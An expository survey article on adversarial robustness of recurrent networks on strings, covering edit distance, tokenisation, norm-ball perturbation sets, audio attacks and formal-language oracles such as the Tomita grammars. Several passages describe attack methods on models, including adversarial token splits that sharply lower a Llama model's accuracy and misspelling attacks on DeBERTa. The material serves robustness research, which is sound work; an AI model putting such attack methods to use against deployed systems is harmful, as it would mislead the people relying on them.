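# Adversarial robustness of recurrent networks on strings, and the difficulty of limiting the allowed edits

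## Recurrent networks, adversarial inputs and the limits set on image changes

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust on a given input if no change to that input within agreed limits can make the model answer wrongly. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, where the limits are numerical and an attacker may change the brightness of the pixels only slightly. Recurrent neural networks usually process strings, such as sentences, program code or DNA. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed set, and sensible limits on changes to strings are much harder to specify.

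### How a recurrent network reads a string

A recurrent network takes in a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Write $x_t$ for the vector (the list of numbers) that stands for the $t$-th symbol, and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that symbol. Starting from a fixed $h_0$, the network computes

$$h_t = \varphi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

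The network multiplies the old state by the matrix $W$ and the vector for the new symbol by the matrix $U$, then adds the two products and the vector $b$. It applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each entry of the result, often the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose values lie between −1 and 1. Training sets $W$, $U$ and $b$, and the network uses the same three at every step, so it can read strings of any length.

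When the string of $T$ symbols ends, an output layer computes a score for each possible label from the last state, $V h_T + c$, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. With two labels, one score and a threshold are enough. For example, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a spam filter whose user decides how high the score must be before a message counts as spam. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead used no output layer and read the answer from one designated number in the final state. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, averaged over all the steps before classifying.

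A toy network with a single hidden number shows how changing one symbol can flip a recurrent network's answer. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s, starts at $h_0 = 0$, updates by $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$, and accepts the string if the last state is above 0.5. On the string 0001000, the state stays at 0 for three steps, jumps to about 0.995 at the 1, and remains above 0.99 to the end. The network accepts exactly the strings that contain a 1. Changing the only 1 in 0001000 to a 0 keeps the state at 0 throughout, so the network rejects the string. If the task is to detect whether a string contains a 1, the answer should flip, because the correct label has changed too.

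The update above belongs to the Elman network, the simplest kind. Wang and colleagues compared it with four variants, which differ in how the old state and the new symbol combine (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry):

- Elman: the network adds the two contributions, $W h_{t-1}$ and $U x_t$, as in the formula above.
- Second-order: $h_{t,i} = \varphi\big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_{t-1,j}\, x_{t,k}\big)$, where every number of the old state multiplies every number of the input.
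- Multiplicative integration: $h_t = \tanh(\alpha \odot U x_t \odot W h_{t-1} + \beta_1 \odot W h_{t-1} + \beta_2 \odot U x_t + b)$, a cheaper mixture of products and sums.
- LSTM (long short-term memory): a second running list, the cell, follows $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, and $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$.
- GRU (gated recurrent unit): $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t$, a weighted average of the old state and a newly computed candidate $\tilde h_t$.

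The letters $f$, $i$, $o$ and $z$ denote gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current symbol and the previous state. The GRU also has a reset gate inside its candidate. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that simple cells are hard to train on long strings. Gates address this because, where the forget gate $f_t$ is close to 1, the cell keeps its old content almost unchanged.

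### Tokens and embeddings

A recurrent network computes with numbers, so the string must first be converted into them. The designer splits the string into tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. The simplest encoding is one-hot, which gives each of the $m$ possible tokens its own vector of $m$ entries, with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. For the alphabet {0, 1}, the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With this encoding, a second-order network in effect has a separate matrix for each token, because the 1 selects that token's matrix and the 0s cancel the others.

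One-hot vectors get unwieldy when the tokens are words, so networks for text mostly use embeddings, which are shorter lists of numbers that stand for the tokens. Papernot and colleagues used a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, plus one special entry for all other words. They mapped each word to an integer, and each integer to a list of 128 numbers.

That leaves 10,001 points in a space of 128 dimensions, and no typed word maps to anything between them. A small step away from the point for "good" gives a list of numbers that matches no word. Any misspelling outside the dictionary maps to the point for the special entry, so changing one letter may move the network's input a long way.

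### Adversarial examples and two demands on the change

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input constructed to make the model give a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as $f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)$, where $f$ is the model and $O$ is the oracle that decides the correct label. For images, the oracle is human judgement. The definition is correct but nearly useless in practice, because anyone searching for adversarial examples would have to consult the oracle about every candidate.

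Researchers start from an input $x$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly and fix a perturbation set $P(x)$, the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The model is robust at $x$ if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $P(x)$. Any $x'$ in $P(x)$ that the model classifies differently from $x$ is an adversarial example.

Everything now depends on $P(x)$. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives two requirements for it: the oracle must still assign the altered input the original label, and the change must be too small for the oracle to notice. A change can meet one requirement and fail the other. Rewriting a film review from start to finish can leave its verdict the same, while inserting the single word "not" often reverses it.

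Whether the model's answer is a mistake depends only on the correct label, not on the size of the change. Researchers limit the size partly because a real attacker may want to stay unnoticed, but mostly because they hope that a small enough change leaves the content alone, so that nobody needs to ask the oracle for the correct label.

### Why the substitute works tolerably for images

A greyscale picture is a list of brightness values, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. The difference between two pictures is therefore also a list of numbers, and a norm measures the size of that difference. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists three norms that researchers in this field use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel.

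Take a strip of four pixels, (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), which is a tiny pattern of light and dark stripes, and alter it in three ways:

| Change | New strip | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the first pixel | (0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nudge every pixel by 0.1 | (1.0, 0.0, 0.8, 0.2) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Slide the stripes along by one pixel | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

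Of the changes in the first two rows, darkening one pixel is the smaller under $L_0$ and the larger under the other two norms. For each norm, the perturbation set is the ball of all pictures $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, for a chosen radius $\varepsilon$.

Such a ball is easy to search. The gradient of the model's error tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it makes the error grow. The fast gradient sign method, which Papernot and colleagues describe, moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

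$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, c(f, x, y)\big),$$

where $c$ is the error and $y$ the correct label. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and signs (+, −, −, +) the strip becomes (1.1, −0.1, 0.7, 0.3). Two of these values are impossible, and clipping repairs them by moving each to the nearest permitted one, which gives (1.0, 0.0, 0.7, 0.3). Attacks that take several steps also clip to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original, a device that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues.

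Clipping pixel values to the brightness range never pushes an image out of the ball. Each original value already lies between 0 and 1, so moving a stray value back to 0 or 1 only brings it closer to the original. The result is always an image, though perhaps an ugly one, because any list of permitted brightness values is an image and pixels don't have to follow a grammar. The network also receives the pixels almost unchanged, so a change found in its input can be applied directly to the image file. Papernot and colleagues identify this as what makes attacks on images simpler than attacks on text.

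That settles validity. The label takes an assumption, and it is easy to miss because it sits in the notation. The usual measure of failure, the robust error, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \neq y\}\Big],$$

the share of inputs for which some change $\Delta$ inside the ball produces a wrong answer. The change varies over the whole ball while $y$ stays put. Nobody asks a person what $x + \Delta$ shows; the label of the original picture stands in for the oracle throughout.

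### A convenience and not a law

An $L_\infty$ limit on image changes is hard to dispute when $\varepsilon$ is very small. One early argument for it was that cameras and image files round brightness to a limited number of levels, so changes smaller than one level carry no information. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and points out that the number of altered pixels also matters to human observers.

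Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, acknowledges that norms are used because they are convenient to program and to study mathematically. He checked how well they separate labels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Under $L_1$, the sum of all the absolute changes, the closest pair with different labels was a 7 and a 9 at a distance of 19.9. Under $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$, images of different digits could be closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. $L_\infty$ separated the labels better. It put the same 7 and 9 at a distance of 0.996, almost the maximum, so a limit well below 1 would keep them apart.

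Even so, a ball excludes many harmless changes. In the last row of the table, the stripes have only moved by one pixel, yet this change is at least as large in every norm as any other in the table. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every test picture of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and found not one altered copy within the usual norm limits, although people would see the same object. A model can therefore be robust to every change within those limits and still fail when the camera tilts. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) replaced the ball with a direct definition of the permitted changes, using an angle of rotation and two shift distances.

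The opposite fault, allowing edits that change what an image shows, is worse, because a model must then give wrong answers to count as robust. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small edits that turn one digit into another. Their program took an MNIST image, searched for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and copied over as much of the difference as was needed to change the digit. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They made 100 such images for each norm and asked people to label them, counting a success when more than 70% agreed on a new label. The program succeeded for 21% of the images at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.3 and for 37% at 0.4. When the researchers edited the images by hand, 88% succeeded at 0.4.

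They then tested a model that had a certificate for 87% of the test pictures. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within 0.4 can alter the model's answer. On the hand-made pictures, all within that limit, the model agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the model's answer stayed the same, but the digit in the picture had changed.

A radius of 0.4 is large when pixel values range from 0 to 1, and handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify. Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no other image task then had models that withstood sizeable changes. But they report that even models trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes below 0.1 did worse on such pictures than undefended models, so the problem is not limited to large radii.

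An ideal distance, free of both faults, would place every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. This is because, with the distance and one labelled example of each class, one could correctly label any new input without the network by giving it the label of the nearest example.

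For images, the norm ball only approximates the set of changes that preserve content, but researchers can shrink $\varepsilon$ until hardly any change of content fits inside it. This does not work for strings. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, so its smallest step is one whole symbol, and in the toy network above one symbol decided the correct answer. A gradient step on an embedding hardly ever ends at a token, and clipping the numbers to a range does not turn them into one. Even a sequence of real words may not be a sentence. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that misled a recurrent network by changing a single word, but the altered sentence was ungrammatical. Anyone who calls a recurrent network robust therefore has to specify which changed inputs it must get right, a question that image researchers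 could mostly pass over by using the norm ball.

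## Measuring the distance between two strings

Researchers usually define a perturbation set for strings by picking a distance and a limit. The attacker may then use any string within that limit of the original. There are several distances to choose from, and each leaves something out.

### Four distances

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. It suits typing errors that replace one character with another. It is undefined for strings of different lengths, and a small shift can make it misleadingly large. The strings 0101 and 1010 differ at all four positions, although shifting either by one place almost produces the other. The norms likewise overstated the difference between the shifted stripes.

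Edit distance handles both cases because it allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. Deleting the first 0 of 0101 and adding a 0 at the end gives 1010, so their edit distance is 2. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, note that edit distance is a metric, so it is the same in both directions and going through a third string never shortens it. But it counts all edits equally. Inserting "not" into a sentence counts as one word edit, the same as inserting "very". Swapping two neighbouring letters, a common typing slip, counts as two character edits.

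Weighted edit distance assigns a weight to each operation and is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one string into the other. A designer might assign 0.2 to replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and 1 to any other substitution. However, someone has to choose the weights, and fixed weights for pairs of words don't account for context. Replacing "good" with "fine" does little harm in "a good film" but ruins the meaning of "she left for good".

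Embedding distance compares the vectors the network uses to represent tokens. For two texts with the same number of tokens, it is the norm of the position-by-position difference between their embeddings. Unlike plain edit distance, it can count some substitutions as smaller than others, so "film" can be closer to "movie" than to "table". But closeness in an embedding mostly reflects how people use words, and training may well place "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. Like Hamming distance, embedding distance computed this way also fails when tokens shift position.

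### Computing edit distance

Infinitely many sequences of edits lead from one string to another, so no program can find the shortest by trying them all. The standard algorithm first solves the problem for the beginnings of the two strings. Let $T[i,j]$ be the edit distance between the first $i$ symbols of $x$ and the first $j$ symbols of $y$. Turning $i$ symbols into nothing takes $i$ deletions, so $T[i,0]=i$, and likewise $T[0,j]=j$. Every other entry follows from three neighbours:

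$$T[i,j]=\min\big\{\,T[i-1,j]+1,\;\; T[i,j-1]+1,\;\; T[i-1,j-1]+\mathbf 1\{x_i\neq y_j\}\,\big\}.$$

The three options are to delete $x_i$, to insert $y_j$, or to pair $x_i$ with $y_j$, which is free if they are equal and costs 1 if they are not. For $x = 0101$ (down the side) and $y = 1010$ (along the top), the table is:

| | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
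| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right entry is the distance, 2. Tracing back through the table from that entry recovers the edits. One sequence deletes the first 0, keeps 101 and inserts a 0 at the end. Another inserts a 1 at the front, keeps 010 and deletes the final 1, so the shortest sequence of edits need not be unique.

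Each entry takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time is proportional to the product of the two lengths. Two strings of 200 symbols need about 40,000 entries, which a computer fills almost instantly. But Backurs and Indyk cite an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes this way would take about 95 years. The fastest exact method they know of is only slightly faster, taking time of order $n^2/\log^2 n$ for strings of length $n$.

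Backurs and Indyk gave a reason for the lack of progress. They proved that an algorithm for edit distance running in time $n^{2-\delta}$, for any fixed $\delta > 0$, would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which is unproved, is that no method can determine whether a logical formula with $N$ true-or-false variables can be satisfied fundamentally faster than trying all $2^N$ assignments.

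The proof uses the problem of deciding, given two collections of 0/1 lists, whether some list in the first and some list in the second never have a 1 in the same place. Earlier work had shown that solving this problem much faster than by comparing all pairs would refute the hypothesis. Backurs and Indyk translate each list entry into a short string. In one collection a 0 becomes 0111 and a 1 becomes 0001; in the other a 0 becomes 0011 and a 1 becomes 1111. The edit distance between two such pieces is 3 if both entries are 1, and 1 otherwise. They join the pieces, with long runs of padding, into two long strings whose edit distance is slightly smaller if such a pair of lists exists. A fast algorithm for edit distance would therefore solve the original problem fast. Their construction needs an alphabet of seven symbols, but *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015)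 reports that the barrier also holds for strings of 0s and 1s.

Wang and colleagues misstate this result in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. They blame the slowness of their method largely on edit distance, call its computation "an old NP-hard problem" and cite Backurs and Indyk. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves any of them in time bounded by a power of the input's length. The table above gives such an algorithm for edit distance. Satisfiability of formulas is NP-hard, which may explain the mix-up, but Backurs and Indyk use it only to separate $n^2$ from something like $n^{1.9}$. Computing a single distance takes very little time for the strings of 200 symbols that Wang and colleagues tested. The larger problem is the number of strings, which they note grows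 exponentially with length.

Approximating the distance is faster than computing it exactly. *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Computing & Embedding Gap Edit Distance* (2020) describes algorithms that get within a constant factor of the true distance in almost linear time, and *Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2026) continues this research. Approximation helps little with robustness, because if the limit is one edit, an answer that may be off by a factor of three cannot separate permitted strings from forbidden ones. Small limits also make the exact computation faster. An entry $T[i,j]$ is never below $|i-j|$, so with a limit of $r$ edits the program can skip every entry more than $r$ places from the diagonal.

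### How many strings lie within one edit

Checking whether a given string lies in the edit ball is easy, but enumerating the whole ball is harder because of its size. A string of length $n$ over an alphabet of $k$ symbols has $n(k-1)$ strings one substitution away, since each position can change to any of $k-1$ other symbols.

Insertions are harder to count because different insertions can give the same string, such as putting a 0 before or after an existing 0. We can count each result once by inserting a symbol only in front of a different symbol or at the end of the string. That leaves $k-1$ choices in front of each of the $n$ symbols and $k$ at the end, so there are $n(k-1)+k$ distinct results. Deletions give at most $n$ strings, and fewer when neighbouring symbols repeat, since deleting any symbol from a run of equal ones gives the same string.

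The string 0001000 from the toy network has 7 neighbours by substitution, 9 by insertion and 3 by deletion. Two of these 19, 0000000 and 000000, contain no 1, so the network correctly changes its answer on them. If robustness required the same answer on the whole edit ball, this network would not count as robust, even though it makes no mistakes.

With words the numbers grow quickly. Take a text of 71 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, the dictionary size that Papernot and colleagues used:

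| Permitted change | Number of different strings |
|---|---|
| One deletion | at most 71 |
| One substitution | 709,929 |
| One insertion | 719,929 |
| Exactly two substitutions | about 248 billion |
| Exactly three substitutions | about 57 quadrillion |

The last two rows come from $\binom{n}{r}(k-1)^r$, the number of ways to choose $r$ positions times the number of ways to replace the symbols there. At a million strings a second, running the network on all single substitutions takes under a second, all pairs almost three days and all triples about 1,800 years.

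A smaller alphabet reduces the number of possible substitutions at each position, but a text has more characters than words. A text of 400 characters, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, has 27,600 possible single-character substitutions. This is consistent with the literature. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) states that an earlier method of proving robustness may need tens of thousands of runs of the network for one text, even when the attacker can replace only one character.

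### Why gradient steps do not carry over

A norm ball around a picture contains far more members than any edit ball around a string, but it is easier to search because every step along the gradient gives another picture. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, describe the obstacle for text using the notation $x+\delta$. Here $x$ is a sequence of symbols and $\delta$ is a list of numbers, so they can be added only after the embedding has turned the symbols into numbers.

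Suppose a vocabulary has three words with two numbers each: "good" at (0.8, 0.3), "fine" at (0.7, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.6, −0.4). The attacker starts from "good", and the gradient shows that lowering both numbers increases the error. A step of 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.2), which is not a word. Moving to the nearest word, the counterpart to clipping a pixel, leads back to "good", so the step has no effect. A step of 0.4 leads to (0.4, −0.1), where the nearest word is "bad". Moving there changes the meaning of the text and leaves the ball, since the second number has fallen by 0.7 and the limit was 0.4, whereas clipping a pixel never takes it past the limit.

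Insertions cause a separate problem. The gradient has one entry for each number in the input, and a word that is not yet there has no numbers, so the gradient gives no direct estimate of what inserting it would do. An insertion also shifts every word after it. In a position-by-position comparison, adding "but" before "the plot is good" changes every position, because "but" is compared with "the", "the" with "plot", and so on, and the final "good" has nothing to be compared with.

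Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that a box describes the edit ball no better. The smallest box around the embeddings of all strings one substitution away spans the lowest to the highest value of each embedding coordinate at each position. Because a substitution can put any token at any position, these ranges cover the whole vocabulary at every position. The box therefore contains every string of that length, including those that differ from the original in every token.

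The gradient is still useful for ranking real strings. Cohen and colleagues list the variants $z$ of a sentence $x$ that one kind of character edit can produce, and pick the one that maximises

$$\langle g,\; E(z)-E(x)\rangle,$$

where $E$ gives the embeddings and $g$ is the gradient of the error at the original sentence. This estimates how much the error would grow if the network's response were a straight line between the two. No step lands between words, because every candidate is already a string. The estimate may be poor, however, since the straight-line picture holds only near the starting point and one character edit can move the embeddings far away.

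### Characters, tokens and words

Whether an edit is small depends on what one counts. Many current language models use pieces of words as tokens, and a single wrong letter can change how the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, divides a word. Cohen and colleagues give examples in which "card" is one token but its misspelling "crd" becomes "c" and "rd". The table compares the edit distance of several changes in three units, supposing that "good" and "bad" are single tokens:

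| Change | Characters | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "card" to "crd" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "would" to "woudd" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "reactivate" to "reactviate" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "good" to "bad" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "revolution" as "re", "v", "ol", "ution" | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A limit of one character permits the misspelling "woudd" but not changing "good" to "bad". A limit of one token lets the attacker reverse a review's verdict by changing "good" to "bad", but rules out every misspelling in the table. A limit of one word allows both kinds of change.

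Cohen and colleagues argue that character edits which break up a token push a sentence outside the ball of embeddings on which defenders train their models, while most word edits stay inside. Their direct evidence is weak: a two-dimensional plot of sentences and a few examples. In another plot, all types of noise shift the embeddings by similar amounts. Their accuracy figures are more persuasive. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, on 1,000 clean examples of a task about how two words are related. It scored 89.8% on clean test data, but 60.7% when they deleted a character and 56.8% when they swapped two. Training against shifts inside an embedding ball hardly helped (60.8% and 57.2%). Training on real misspellings, chosen by the ranking formula above, raised the scores to 65.1% and 62.8%.

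In the table's last row, the text does not change, but its division into tokens does. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. A string can have several token sequences, but a tokeniser normally produces only one of them, and models train on that one. They measure the distance between token sequences with a weighted edit distance, in which each insertion has weight 1 and each deletion has weight 0. The distance from the single token "revolution" to its four pieces is therefore 4, while the distance back is 1. Because the distance is not symmetric, it is not a metric.

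A Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on exercises about the letters in words, answered 94% correctly with the usual tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.1% under an attack that searched for the most damaging way to split the same questions into tokens. Training on randomly chosen splits raised accuracy under the same attack to 69.6%. Exercises about letters are probably an extreme case. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a larger Llama model lost only about two points when the splits were random. The attacker also needs to feed tokens to the model directly, because the tokeniser splits typed text in the usual way.

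Both studies tested transformers, not recurrent networks. Transformers process the tokens of a text together, whereas a recurrent network updates a state one token at a time. The tokeniser splits the text before the network processes it, so a recurrent network using the same tokeniser would receive the same broken tokens and need extra steps to read them. It is an open question how much accuracy it would lose. A network that reads single characters avoids the splitting but has to process longer strings.

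### Speech and sensor readings

Strings pose two difficulties. They are discrete, so there are no intermediate values between one symbol and another. They are also hard to align, because an insertion or deletion shifts everything after it, and a position-by-position comparison then matches the wrong parts. Speech recordings and sensor readings have only the alignment problem, because they consist of numbers that an attacker can change by small amounts. Comparing them with strings shows how much of the difficulty with strings comes from discreteness.

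Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a system that turns speech into text with an LSTM network. A recording is a list of 16,000 numbers per second, each a whole number of 16 bits, which is fine enough to treat as continuous. Carlini and Wagner followed the image researchers' preference for $L_\infty$ and measured the loudest point of the change against the loudest point of the recording, in decibels:

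$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=\max_i 20\log_{10}|\delta_i|-\max_i 20\log_{10}|x_i|.$$

They followed the gradient back through the system to the sound itself and clipped the result to the range that the file format allows. On 100 recordings, with ten randomly chosen false transcriptions each, the attack succeeded every time. The average change was −31 dB, meaning its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. The middle 95% of the changes ranged from −45 dB (about 0.5%) to −15 dB (about 18%). So gradient steps and clipping, the methods used on images, also work well on a recurrent network if its input is continuous.

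Decibels are also an imperfect measure of what people hear. Carlini and Wagner expected a small enough change to be inaudible, but a year later Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily hear the changes such attacks made. They used auditory masking, in which louder sounds in the recording hide the change, and tested the result on listeners. Decibels also ignore alignment. Starting a recording a hundredth of a second later moves every value by 160 places, so the difference between the two versions can be as loud as the recording itself, though nobody would notice the delay.

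Dynamic time warping is a distance that tolerates such delays. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, compute it with a table much like the one for edit distance:

$$D[i,j]=|x_i-z_j|+\min\big\{\,D[i-1,j-1],\;\; D[i-1,j],\;\; D[i,j-1]\,\big\}.$$

Here $x_i$ and $z_j$ are single readings from the two signals. One reading may pair with several consecutive readings of the other signal, and each pairing adds the difference between the two values to the distance, so there is no fixed penalty for an insertion. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) states the rules for pairing. The first readings of the two signals must pair with each other, as must the last, and the pairings in between may not go backwards or skip a reading.

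For the stripes (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and their shifted copy (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the absolute differences position by position add up to 3.2. Warping matches equal values and leaves a difference of 0.8 at each end, for a total of 1.6. With 100 readings, the position-by-position sum rises to 80, while the warping distance remains 1.6. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a small time shift raises the norm distance from 0.2 to 1.4 and leaves the warping distance at 0.2.

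The signals (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) are at warping distance zero, because the single 1 in the first can pair with all three 1s in the second, and the final 0 in the second can pair with the last three 0s in the first. If the correct label depends on how long a pulse lasts, every warping ball, however small, contains signals whose correct label differs from that of the signal at its center. Belkhouja and colleagues guard against extreme stretching by excluding pairings that match a few readings with very many.

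Belkhouja and colleagues also argue that warping distance separates the classes better than straight-line distance does. On WISDM, one of their datasets, some signals with different labels lie within a straight-line distance of 2 of each other, while standard attacks needed changes of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of signals. Attacks that large could therefore change the correct label. But they also prove that every signal within a given straight-line distance of another is within the same warping distance of it, since pairing readings position by position is always allowed. A warping limit therefore allows every label change that an equal straight-line limit allows, and can be safer only if a smaller limit is enough to cover the changes of interest. Their experiments used convolutional networks, which slide a small filter along the signal, rather than recurrent ones.

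Liu and colleagues give what they describe as the first certificate for this distance. They convert a radius certified for the straight-line distance into one for warping. This yields a certificate only if the original radius exceeds a threshold, which grows with how much the signal fluctuates within the time window that warping may use. Signals with rapid swings are therefore hard to certify. For the strip of four stripes, with warping by at most one place, the threshold is 1.6, the same as the straight-line distance to the shifted copy.

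Time warping cannot directly replace edit distance on strings because it ignores repeats, so the distance between 010 and 01110 would be 0. ERP distance, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues use, suits strings better. It compares sequences of vectors, adding $\|a-b\|$ for pairing $a$ with $b$ and $\|a\|$ for leaving $a$ unpaired. The distance between 010 and 01110 is then 2. If the vectors are one-hot and the norm is the largest absolute entry, every insertion, deletion and substitution adds exactly 1, and ERP distance equals edit distance. Unlike edit distance, it also applies to the real-valued vectors inside a network, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues can track the effect of a limited number of edits from one layer to the next.

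## Formal languages, where every edit can be judged exactly

A changed string's distance from the original does not give its correct label. For a film review, only a reader can supply that label, but for some formal languages a simple machine can compute it for every possible string. Researchers can then check every string within a given edit distance of the original, separate those that keep the original label from those that don't, and see whether any limit on distance would have separated them the same way.

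### Finite automata and the Tomita grammars

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, as a recurrent network does, but its memory has only finitely many possible states. Wang and colleagues define an automaton by an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and otherwise rejects the string. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

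For example, an automaton can recognize the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000 by tracking only how many 0s it has just read in a row. It needs four states: none, one, two, and a trap for three or more. A 0 moves it one state further, a 1 returns it to "none", and nothing takes it out of the trap. On 00100 it goes through one, two, none, one, two and accepts. On 00000 it enters the trap at the third symbol and rejects.

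This language is one of seven that Tomita introduced in 1982, which researchers have used ever since to test what recurrent networks learn. Their automata have only two to five states, and the correct label for every string is known. In the table below, a star means any number of repetitions, including none. The last column shows how many of the 12 neighbours of 0011 at edit distance 1 (four by substitution, six by insertion and two by deletion) share its label.

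| Grammar | Accepted strings | 0011 is | Neighbours with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* (only 1s) | rejected | 12 |
| 2 | (10)* (10 repeated) | rejected | 12 |
| 3 | an even number of 0s follows every odd run of 1s | accepted | 8 |
| 4 | no 000 | accepted | 10 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | accepted | 0 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | accepted | 0 |
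| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* (at most four blocks, in this order) | accepted | 12 |

(In grammar 3, a string may end in an odd run of 1s, because zero is an even number.) Every row uses the same string and the same edits. A robust network must keep its answer on all 12 neighbours under grammar 7, but a correct network must change its answer on all 12 under grammar 5.

### Which edits a robust network must withstand

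Wang and colleagues built their definition of robustness around such an oracle. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the label that the automaton gives to $x$, $\mathcal X_\mu$ for the set of strings with label $\mu$, and $d$ for the distance. Their perturbation set reaches as far as the nearest string with a different label:

$$\mathcal P(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le d(x,\mathcal X_\mu)\},\qquad \mu\neq\lambda(x).$$

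A network $f$, which gives a score $f_\mu$ to each label, is robust at $x$ if no string $x'$ satisfies all three of these conditions:

$$x'\in\mathcal P(x),\qquad \lambda(x')=\lambda(x),\qquad f_{\lambda(x)}(x')<\max_{\mu\ne\lambda(x)}f_\mu(x').$$

An adversarial example must be close enough to the original string, have the same correct label, and receive a higher score for some other label than for the correct one.

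Only the second condition, which checks every candidate with the automaton, keeps the correct label fixed. Wang and colleagues explain the distance bound as a way to do this, but the sign $\le$ admits the nearest string with a different label, since that string lies exactly at the bound. Replacing $\le$ with $<$ would exclude it, but when that string is one edit away, the set would contain only $x$.

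Choosing a different limit on edit distance would not help, as the language "no 000" (binary strings that do not contain 000) shows. A single substitution can turn 00100 into 10100, which has the same label, or into 00000, which has the opposite label. Of the 15 strings one edit away from 00100, 11 keep its label and 4 do not (00000, 0000, 000100 and 001000). All 15 are at the same distance, so no limit on distance can allow the 11 and exclude the 4.

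Under 1*, whether an edit to 1111 changes the label depends on the kind of edit. Every substitution puts in a 0, as does half of the possible insertions at each position, and the resulting string is rejected. Inserting a 1 gives 11111 and deleting a 1 gives 111, which are the only strings still accepted among the 11 that are one edit away.

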